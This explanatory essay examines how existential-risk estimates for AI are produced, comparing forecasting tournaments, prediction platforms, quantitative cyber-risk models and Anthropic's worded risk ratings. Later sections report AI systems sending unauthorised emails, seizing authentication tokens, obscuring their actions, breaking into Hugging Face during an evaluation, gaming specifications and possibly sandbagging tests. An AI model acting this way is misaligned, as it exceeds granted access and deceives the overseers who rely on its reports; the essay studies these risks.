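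Forecasters estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes futures in which billions of people live on under AI systems they can never control. One commenter, whose views were otherwise close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

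The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The Institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of this gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The fact that it hardly closed is more informative. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

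The Institute found moderate evidence that the groups no longer misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger said in the interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. His claim is reasonable, but nobody has tried a discussion that long.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. For each crux, forecasters estimated the probability of the event, and the probability of catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't. In one of the Institute's worked examples, a concerned person starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and gives an event a 20% chance. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the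 chance of each outcome, is 25%, as consistency requires.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average, leaving about 95% of their disagreement in place.

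Some answers would matter more than the average suggests. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate about tenfold, from 0.1% to about 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%, if the finding never comes.

These conditional answers show more about how firm the estimates are than the medians do, because participants say what evidence would change their minds and by how much. A sceptic who could move from 0.1% to 1% after one test result holds that estimate less firmly than one who would stay at 0.1%. But participants can be wrong about how they would react, and the exercise covers only the evidence they were asked about.

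The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. These differences might explain why more discussion of AI changed so little, though the project didn't measure how much of the gap they account for.

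### Closer agreement over a thousand years

A survey after the tournament had already suggested that part of the disagreement was about timing. The Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that, under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and little more than twice for 2200.

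When the adversarial collaboration extended the period to a thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% for a set of bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups also gave nearly the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant answered 2045.

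Rodriguez took this to mean that the sceptics mainly expect things to take longer to go wrong. The comparison alone can't establish that, because the question with the longer deadline also covered more outcomes, including misaligned AI halving the human population and average self-reported well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2 percentage points would fall before 2100, about 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by that date. They may have expected most of the danger to come later, or they may have been thinking mostly of outcomes short of extinction and collapse. Asking the original question with only the deadline changed would have distinguished the two explanations.

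### Which forecasters were more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast across all participants was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using medians for questions of this kind.

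Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

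The resolved questions don't show whether the experts' 3% for extinction is the better estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risks. That finding doesn't settle the matter, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology, and accuracy about the price of hydrogen, for example, is little guide to accuracy about the danger of AI. The four AI benchmarks are too few for a separate test, and accurately predicting how fast AI improves doesn't guarantee a correct judgment of whether it will kill everyone. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

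The Institute has since started LEAP, a panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. If the same people answer the same questions each time, readers can see whether the two sides move closer together as evidence comes in. One forecast, apparently from this panel, is about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasting accuracy with that of superforecasters. In the Institute's summary, which appears in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expects AI systems to pass the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The summary doesn't include quartiles for these dates or any individual's range.

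## What do prediction platforms show around their headline number?

A question on a prediction platform can stay open for decades while people revise their answers. Metaculus has several such questions about AI and human extinction, and anyone who signs up can answer. On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster enters a single probability and can't attach a range to it.

Metaculus's headline figure is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, orders them from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. With 76 forecasters, the newest 11 forecasts carry just over half the weight, so a few new or updated forecasts can move the headline figure.

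Old forecasts get less weight but can stay in the headline number for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. On a question that runs from 2024 to 2100, a forecast can stand for about seven and a half years without being reaffirmed.

### Quartiles of people and quartiles of dates

On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster draws a probability distribution using up to five curves with adjustable weights. Metaculus combines these distributions and displays the median and quartiles of the result. For example, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human would die. In November 2025, the median was July 2046 and the quartiles were July 2033 and 2084, with 71 forecasters. The question assumes that AI causes extinction, so this range does not indicate how likely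 that is.

The range also combines each person's uncertainty about the date with disagreement between people, as the averaged curves in AI Impacts' surveys do. A range beside a yes-or-no forecast means something different. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gave "28% (13% - 54%)" as the probability that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The figures in brackets are apparently the quartiles of the single probabilities that forecasters gave, so they show only how much forecasters disagreed, although the page uses the same layout for both kinds of question. By June 2026, the headline for the same question was just "25% chance", with a histogram under a separate tab.

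### A median of 1% and a mean of 19%

Metaculus user lbiii (2024) posed the most direct question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. It closes on 1 January 2100 and is scheduled to resolve that July. At the end of October 2025, the Community Prediction was 2%, with 76 forecasters.

An earlier copy of the page, from January 2025, shows how much such a headline can leave out. Beside the histogram, Metaculus displayed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% from 44 forecasters. If half of the answers were no higher than 1%, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. Another question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), had the same pattern in October 2024, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2% from 70 forecasters.

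*Metaculus and medians* similarly argues that a headline forecast of monkeypox infections in 2022 was at least four times too low because it was the median of a lopsided distribution. Metaculus chose the median partly because outliers barely affect it, a reasonable precaution on a public website where some high answers may be jokes or protests. But when the upper half of the answers averages 37%, the high answers are more than a few outliers, and the mean should appear next to the median.

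The histogram is less informative at the low end because Metaculus accepts no forecast below 0.1%. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has to enter the same number as someone who thinks it is one in a thousand. The tournament's superforecasters had a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, a thousand times lower than the platform's minimum.

### Do the answers fit together?

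jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, asks about extinction from any cause. The Ragnarök series instead reaches near-extinction through a chain, which starts with Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. The next question asks whether AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe, and the last link asks whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. The table gives the latest values found, with an older row where only the older page displayed the spread.

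| Metaculus question | Community Prediction | Displayed spread | Forecasters | Date of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | none | 76 | 29 October 2025 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 2% | none | 142 | 28 October 2025 |
| Humans extinct before 2100, any cause | 1% | none | about 1,700 | 15 November 2025 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 10–60% | 398 | 11 August 2025 |
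| AI is the cause, if a catastrophe occurs | 28% | 13–54% | 410 | 11 August 2025 |
| The same question, latest value | 25% | none | 468 | 21 June 2026 |
| At least 95% die, if an AI catastrophe occurs | 45% | 13–86% | 241 | 30 December 2024 |

Multiplying 35%, 28% and 45% gives a probability of about 4.4% that AI kills at least 95% of humanity. This is more than twice the direct estimate of 2%, but the two events differ, since a 95% loss would still leave roughly 400 million people. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100 (44 forecasters, November 2025). Multiplying 4.4% by 22% gives about 1%, close to the direct estimate.

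The direct estimates are harder to reconcile. Extinction from any cause can't be less probable than extinction from AI, yet the estimates were 1% for any cause and 2% for AI. The most likely reason is that different people answered the two questions. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that Community Predictions on the same topic can be fairly inconsistent for this reason. Rounding could also make the gap look larger than it is, and a population below 5,000 isn't quite extinction.

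The aggregation method can matter even more. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes two figures, from some time after the 2022 tournament, for the chance of near-extinction by 2100 implied by the Ragnarök series as a whole. One method gave 12.16%, while the Metaculus Prediction, a model that weighted forecasters by their track records, gave only 3.66%. The two methods had been almost equally accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, so past accuracy gave readers little reason to prefer either figure. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its record remains available only in a separate tool.

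### A price instead of a set of answers

On Manifold, a prediction market, people buy YES or NO shares with a play currency called mana, and the latest price serves as the probability. Traders never enter their own probabilities. Someone who buys YES at 18% presumably thinks the event is more likely than that, but their estimate could be 20% or 90%. Readers can see disagreement only when people trade in opposite directions.

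A few small trades can also move the price a long way. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a market on whether a major public statement about AI risk would appear. Like all Manifold markets, it opened at 50%. Traders with no evidence that a statement was coming quickly bid it down to 10%. One person's bets of around 300 mana (about $3) then caused visible spikes. A reader who saw only the price during a spike would not have known that it reflected one person's view.

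### Why the Brier score asks for one number

Platforms encourage honest forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance and states a probability *q*. The expected penalty is

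0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9*q*² = 0.09 + (*q* − 0.1)².

This is lowest, at 0.09, when *q* is 10%. Stating 5% raises it to 0.0925, and stating 20% raises it to 0.10.

Suppose another forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. That person's overall probability is also 10%, so the formula and the best answer are the same. The two forecasters therefore get the same score, and mentioning the range would not improve it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform instead uses a logarithmic rule, which penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. This rule also scores only one probability on a yes-or-no question.

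Ranges can be scored when the outcome is a date or a quantity. To elicit a 90th percentile for a date, a rule can deduct 0.9 points for each year the event comes after the stated date and 0.1 points for each year it comes before. The forecaster then does best by naming the date that they think the event has a 10% chance of coming after. Metaculus scores the whole distribution by the probability density the forecaster placed at the actual date. Neither method works for a range of 3% to 8% around the probability of extinction, because the outcome can only be yes or no.

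### Bets that nobody can collect

Someone who buys YES on human extinction can't collect if they are right, so a trader interested only in profit should pay nothing for it, even if they think extinction is 50% likely. Buying NO is hardly more attractive, because a position that costs 95 mana in 2026 and pays 100 in 2100 earns about 0.07% a year. Traders who think extinction is overpriced therefore have little reason to correct the price. Manifold has at times offered interest-free loans on bets, which reduces the cost of waiting but doesn't help YES buyers.

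*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concludes that these prices aren't very informative and "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", which is more exact because people with more mana can have more influence on the result.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, but their scores have the same problem. Only administrators can resolve a question, and they can't do so if everyone is dead. A forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives gets the best score by entering 0.1%, whatever they believe, so a scoring rule that is normally proper isn't proper here. Metaculus warns in its policy about the reverse problem, that questions with no clear way to resolve as No create bad incentives unless administrators annul them.

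The mean in January 2025 was 19.1%, so many forecasters are evidently not trying to earn these points. Their high answers may well be sincere. But neither the high nor the low answers are tested in the way that gives the platform its good record on ordinary questions.

### Smaller disasters

One workaround is to ask about disasters that would leave enough people alive to resolve the question. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* stood at 18% in April 2025, with nine traders. Its *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders.

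One commenter on the second market objects that if AI kills more than 5% of humans, it will most likely kill everyone. On that view, the market measures the chance of an unusual case in which hundreds of millions die but Manifold keeps running, so a low price is compatible with a high risk of extinction. Someone who expects AI disasters to vary widely in size would find the same price reassuring.

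Scrooge McDuck proposes using smaller AI disasters as evidence about larger ones, because plagues, wars and financial disasters tend to follow power laws. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles. The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is, since killing everyone means roughly 800 times as many deaths as killing ten million. If the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, 18% for ten million deaths becomes about 0.6% for everyone. If it is inversely proportional to the death toll itself, the result is about 0.02%. There is no good reason to assume that an AI system deliberately seizing power belongs on the same curve as accidents.

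These questions are hard to combine because their terms differ. The ten-million market doesn't add up unrelated disasters. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* adds up incidents from different systems within a year, but excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two questions, and the one with the higher death toll received the higher probability, probably because it also counted malicious use and economic damage.

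### Conditional questions and later opinions

Chains of conditional questions let forecasters consider one step at a time, but they don't make the last step much easier to check. If a conditional question's condition doesn't occur, Metaculus annuls the question and nobody's answer is scored. The last Ragnarök question requires an AI catastrophe, and based on the August 2025 figures, there is about a 90% chance that this catastrophe never happens.

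The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* looks for near-term indicators of AI risk, much like the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. Researchers wrote questions based on interviews with 24 people, including 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 given different answers to those questions. A question counted as more informative if the forecasters expected its answer to change their own estimates more. By this measure, the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. That is encouraging, though eight people is a small group.

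Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the extinction question on the platform with four of these indicators and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if the indicator event happens and if it doesn't. The indicators can resolve within years or decades, so forecasters will get scores for predicting them, but their conditional probabilities of extinction can't be scored until 2100.

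Conditional answers can already be checked for consistency, because the overall probability has to lie between the two answers in each pair. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market with two traders on the same extinction question, effectively fails this check. In May 2026 it gave extinction a 13% chance if deep-learning revenue doubled every two years until 2030 and 5% if it didn't. It also gave 45% if an AI system was shut down for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if none was. Only an overall probability of 13% fits both pairs, and that requires certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will occur.

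Other markets resolve on what people will later believe. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* resolves by a poll of experts in 2100 about how high the estimate of AI risk should have been in 2023. It stood at 38% in September 2025 with 17 traders. Those experts will know that humanity survived, which may lower their answers, and the market's creator will probably be dead. A 2024 Manifold market uses AI Impacts' survey of researchers instead, so it can resolve much sooner. Like the tournament's reciprocal scoring, it rewards predicting other people's opinions. Traders also had to ask which of the survey's questions would count, since different wordings had produced different medians.

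## Do any estimates separate measurement from judgment?

Researchers measure many things that bear on existential risk from AI, such as how well AI systems perform on hacking tasks and how often they misbehave in tests. The surveys, tournaments and platforms described so far mostly collect judgments. No published estimate appears to combine the two in a way readers can check. Studies that start from measurements don't estimate the probability of extinction, and people who do estimate it rarely show how any measurement affected their number.

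### Evidence graded claim by claim

An author can also grade the evidence without giving a probability, as Hadshar (2023) did in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* for several claims behind the argument that misaligned AI will seek power. She drew on published research, a database of examples and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics.

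| Claim | Theory | Observations by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming: systems learn the goal their designers specified, but it differs from what the designers wanted | Supported under some assumptions | Strong, with dozens of examples and some harm |
| Goal misgeneralisation: systems learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in use | Plausible, because systems often fail in new conditions | Weak, with demonstrations only |
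| Power-seeking: systems with misaligned goals try to gain power | Strong, including formal proofs | Weak, with toy examples only |

In one example of specification gaming, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. The examples of goal misgeneralisation were more artificial. Researchers trained one agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

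Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both accept this conclusion. Her grades show which claims rest on observation, but not how much an observation should change anyone's estimate.

Her interviews suggest that the effect may be limited. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, guessed that her thinking was based about 60% on theoretical arguments and 40% on empirical examples, but said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit". Another researcher agreed that the details of current systems' abilities didn't matter much to their view. Even a complete list of measured inputs would explain only part of such people's estimates.

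### Evidence since 2023

Hadshar found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. There is now some evidence of such behaviour on a small scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that its model Opus 4.6 had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company also saw the model aggressively acquire authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and computer systems, during internal pilot use. In an April update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of that model had actively obscured what they were doing.

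The pilot use involved real work, so Hadshar's grade for power-seeking needs updating. But taking a token to finish a task is very different from trying to disempower humanity. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to the model trying to complete its objective by any means possible, which fits specification gaming at least as well as power-seeking.

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, bases his main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) on this difference in degree. He points out that most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants total control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would pursue power to an extreme degree. He writes that no existing example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to illustrating this.

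In a small test, Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. Hadshar had warned that a language model's stated desire for power may only imitate its training text, and so may a stated refusal. Neither is good evidence of what a far more capable system would do. The observations have improved since 2023, but deciding how far to extrapolate from them still takes judgment.

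### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

To estimate the probability of harm from a benchmark score, someone has to judge what people could do with a system that achieves it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, breaks this judgment into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

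The expected annual loss from one type of attack is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For example, if 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of groups and the success rate, the expected loss would be $40 million a year.

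| Part of the estimate | Basis | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses without AI | Past attack rates, case studies and industry data, with expert review | Both |
| What an AI system can do | Scores on Cybench (40 hacking-contest tasks) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities) | Measured |
| Which benchmark tasks are hardest | Fastest human solving times for Cybench, a language model's rankings for BountyBench | Measured for Cybench, judged for BountyBench |
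| How AI changes each factor | Nine experts for one type of attack, a language model for the others | Judged |
| Total loss | Simulation | Calculated from the rest |

The experts estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. The benchmark score only determines which of their estimates applies. A new model's score can therefore change the estimated loss without any new judgment, but the size of the change depends entirely on judgments already made.

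SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to assess ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and each level of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. With ten factors and five levels, that could mean 50 sets of answers per person. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters before each gave final estimates alone.

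### What the experts' ranges showed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

The finding is consistent with experts disagreeing about the probability of extinction. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but the second is a hundred times the first.

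Because the experts gave ranges and not just point estimates, SaferAI could also check whether they were less certain when they disagreed with the group. Someone whose best guess is far from those of well-informed colleagues has a reason to be less sure, and so to give a wider range. For each expert, SaferAI calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlations averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts' ranges hardly reflected how unusual their views were. Those experts may have been overconfident or underconfident, although the whole group could also have been wrong.

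SaferAI combined the estimates by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. This avoids the main problem with Bates's simulation, which mixed different people's answers in one chain. But the model doesn't directly link an attack's chance of success to the number of attackers who try it. If easier attacks attract more attackers, the average loss it calculates may be too low.

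The shape of a range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities, SaferAI fits a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. If *a* is 1 and *m* is 2, the mean is 6.5 when *b* is 30 and 2 when *b* is 3.

This effect distorted some results for the types of attack that no human experts assessed. SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists and estimate the factors. Its ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the means. Partly as a result, simulated losses from espionage and from ransomware against large companies were lower when attackers used the AI systems of late 2025 than when they used no AI. For ransomware against small businesses, where SaferAI could compare the two sets of estimates,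 human experts predicted much larger increases in losses than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. That seems right, because a single language model supplied the estimates for eight of the nine types of attack. The method is more useful for showing where people disagree, since a critic can challenge a particular benchmark or range instead of the whole total.

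### Why the method stops before extinction

SaferAI also intends the method to cover loss of control over AI, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method starts from the losses that occur without AI, and loss of control has none. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also said that the lack of precedents made estimates difficult. Extinction is the extreme case of a risk where rare events cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates such risks, and recommend modelling them separately.

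They also do not add up their scenarios into a total risk. They found that each scenario needed so much detail to be credible that they had to cover a narrower range of scenarios. An incomplete set would leave out an unknown part of the probability of extinction.

Errors in the measurements could also affect every scenario at once. A model may score lower in tests than it could, because the testers haven't found the best way to use it or because it deliberately underperforms. All the estimates based on its scores would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would outweigh every other input if they included it.

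Even for cyberattacks, SaferAI's method leaves out some of the uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks risk analyses by how informative they are, from those that only identify the worst case to those that present a family of curves showing the probability of each level of harm and how confident the analysts are in those probabilities. SaferAI's curves show uncertainty about the average annual loss but not how much losses vary from year to year.

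Other attempts to turn test results into risk estimates also cover only harms less severe than extinction. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who estimates how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza. He shows explicitly how he converts capability into risk, but he starts from a hypothetical test result. Wisakanto and co-authors propose that assessors use a scale of harm that reaches global catastrophe, with likelihoods in broad bands. Assessors would still have to judge which band applies.

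The adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI comes closest to separating measurement from judgment. Participants estimated how much certain test results would change their probability of existential catastrophe. Each result would be a measurement, and the change in the estimate is a judgment that readers can inspect. But the participants didn't separate the two in their starting estimates, so readers can't see how existing measurements affected those estimates.

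### Ratings in words

Companies that develop AI can measure their own models more directly than outsiders can. Their safety frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require safeguards when a model crosses one. Murray and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't estimate the risk itself. Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models, but it does so in words rather than numbers.

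| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. In February, it applied nearly the same definition to Opus 4.6 and excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. The ratings come without probabilities, so one reader might take "very low" to mean 1% and another one in a million. The ratings also describe the risk from particular models, and a catastrophe needn't involve extinction, so they can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's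 5%.

Anthropic explains what its ratings are based on. In the pilot, it went through ways a model might cause harm and assessed how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its behavioural tendencies and the chance of detection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on experience with earlier models, training incentives and the results of alignment tests. The April update lists safeguards alongside the rating, including monitoring during training and internal security controls. Most p(doom) figures come with far less evidence, but readers still can't see how much each item affects Anthropic's rating.

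METR (2026) reviewed the February assessment and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is a measurement, and it is useful evidence against frequent failures. It is much weaker evidence against rare disasters, because a month without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the annual probability of one is 1% or 0.01%.

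The August assessment had less outside scrutiny. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so, and recommends that the Trust request one next time.

### A formula without numbers

In August, Anthropic also set out its reasoning about misalignment as a formula. The formula separates misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from severe misalignment that it may have missed, which could be pervasive or limited to particular contexts. For each kind, the formula multiplies roughly the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would be expected to cause and the probability that safeguards fail to prevent that harm.

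Anthropic's assessment resembles a premise chain with words in place of numbers. Anthropic rates the probability of known misalignment as high, because it has observed examples, but rates the expected harm and the chance that safeguards fail as low. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. Readers can see which factors keep the total down, but they can't calculate the total without knowing what "low" means. Two low probabilities multiply to 1% if "low" means 10%, but to 0.01% if it means 1%.

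Several of the ratings depend on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them secretly undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. If the claim is true, not having observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If it is false, several factors could all be higher than Anthropic thinks. Multiplying separate ratings hides this connection, as does treating related premises as independent.

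### A rating that rose with uncertainty

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August partly because it had become less certain, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, including a July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic said this incident made it less confident that severe misalignment would appear only in models deliberately trained to have it. It still thought catastrophic harm from the misaligned behaviour it knew about was unlikely.

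Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. If a company had put a probability at 0.1% but now considers 0.1% and 2% equally likely, its overall probability has risen to about 1%. But readers who see only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the company has evidence of greater danger or has lost confidence in its earlier evidence.

Anthropic kept its rating of the risks of AI automating research and development at "low" but said it was less confident than before. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based evaluations in this area have saturated. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't show how much more capable they have become. SaferAI avoids saturated benchmarks for this reason.

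Anthropic had already filled much of this gap with judgment in February. Most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. Such a survey measures what staff believe about a model's abilities rather than the abilities themselves. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff members all gave the same answer, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. In August, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" and reported its reduced confidence separately. Climate scientists routinely make the same distinction, using two scales.

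## What would a range or a confidence rating add to a probability?

A separate statement of confidence may be useless to someone who has a single decision to make and no time to learn more. Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each consequence by its probability and adds up the results. The calculation does not use a second number for how firm the probability is.

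Suppose a safety measure costs $4 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. One official is sure that the chance of the disaster is 5%. Another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Without the measure, the sure official expects to lose $5 billion. The unsure official expects to lose $1 billion in one case and $9 billion in the other, which also averages $5 billion. Both should pay for the measure. The expected loss rises in direct proportion to the probability, so only the mean of the possible probabilities matters. (The median can be much lower, as it was in Bates's simulation.)

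Bayesians treat degrees of belief, or credences, as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. The Bayesian case for giving one number is that a credence already includes any doubt about it.

The argument applies to a single decision made on existing evidence. Suppose the officials could first commission a study that would reveal whether the chance is 1% or 9%. If it is 1%, they should skip the measure and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. If it is 9%, they should pay the $4 billion. With the study, the average cost is $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion, so the unsure official should pay up to $1.5 billion for it, while the sure official should pay nothing. If both had published only "5%", a research funder could not tell their situations apart.

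Uncertainty about a risk also matters when the same unknown risk recurs. If the risk of existential catastrophe is certain to be 10% in every century, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% in every century or 19% in every century, it is still 10% for the first century, but the chance of surviving all ten is 51%.

### How far could new evidence move an estimate?

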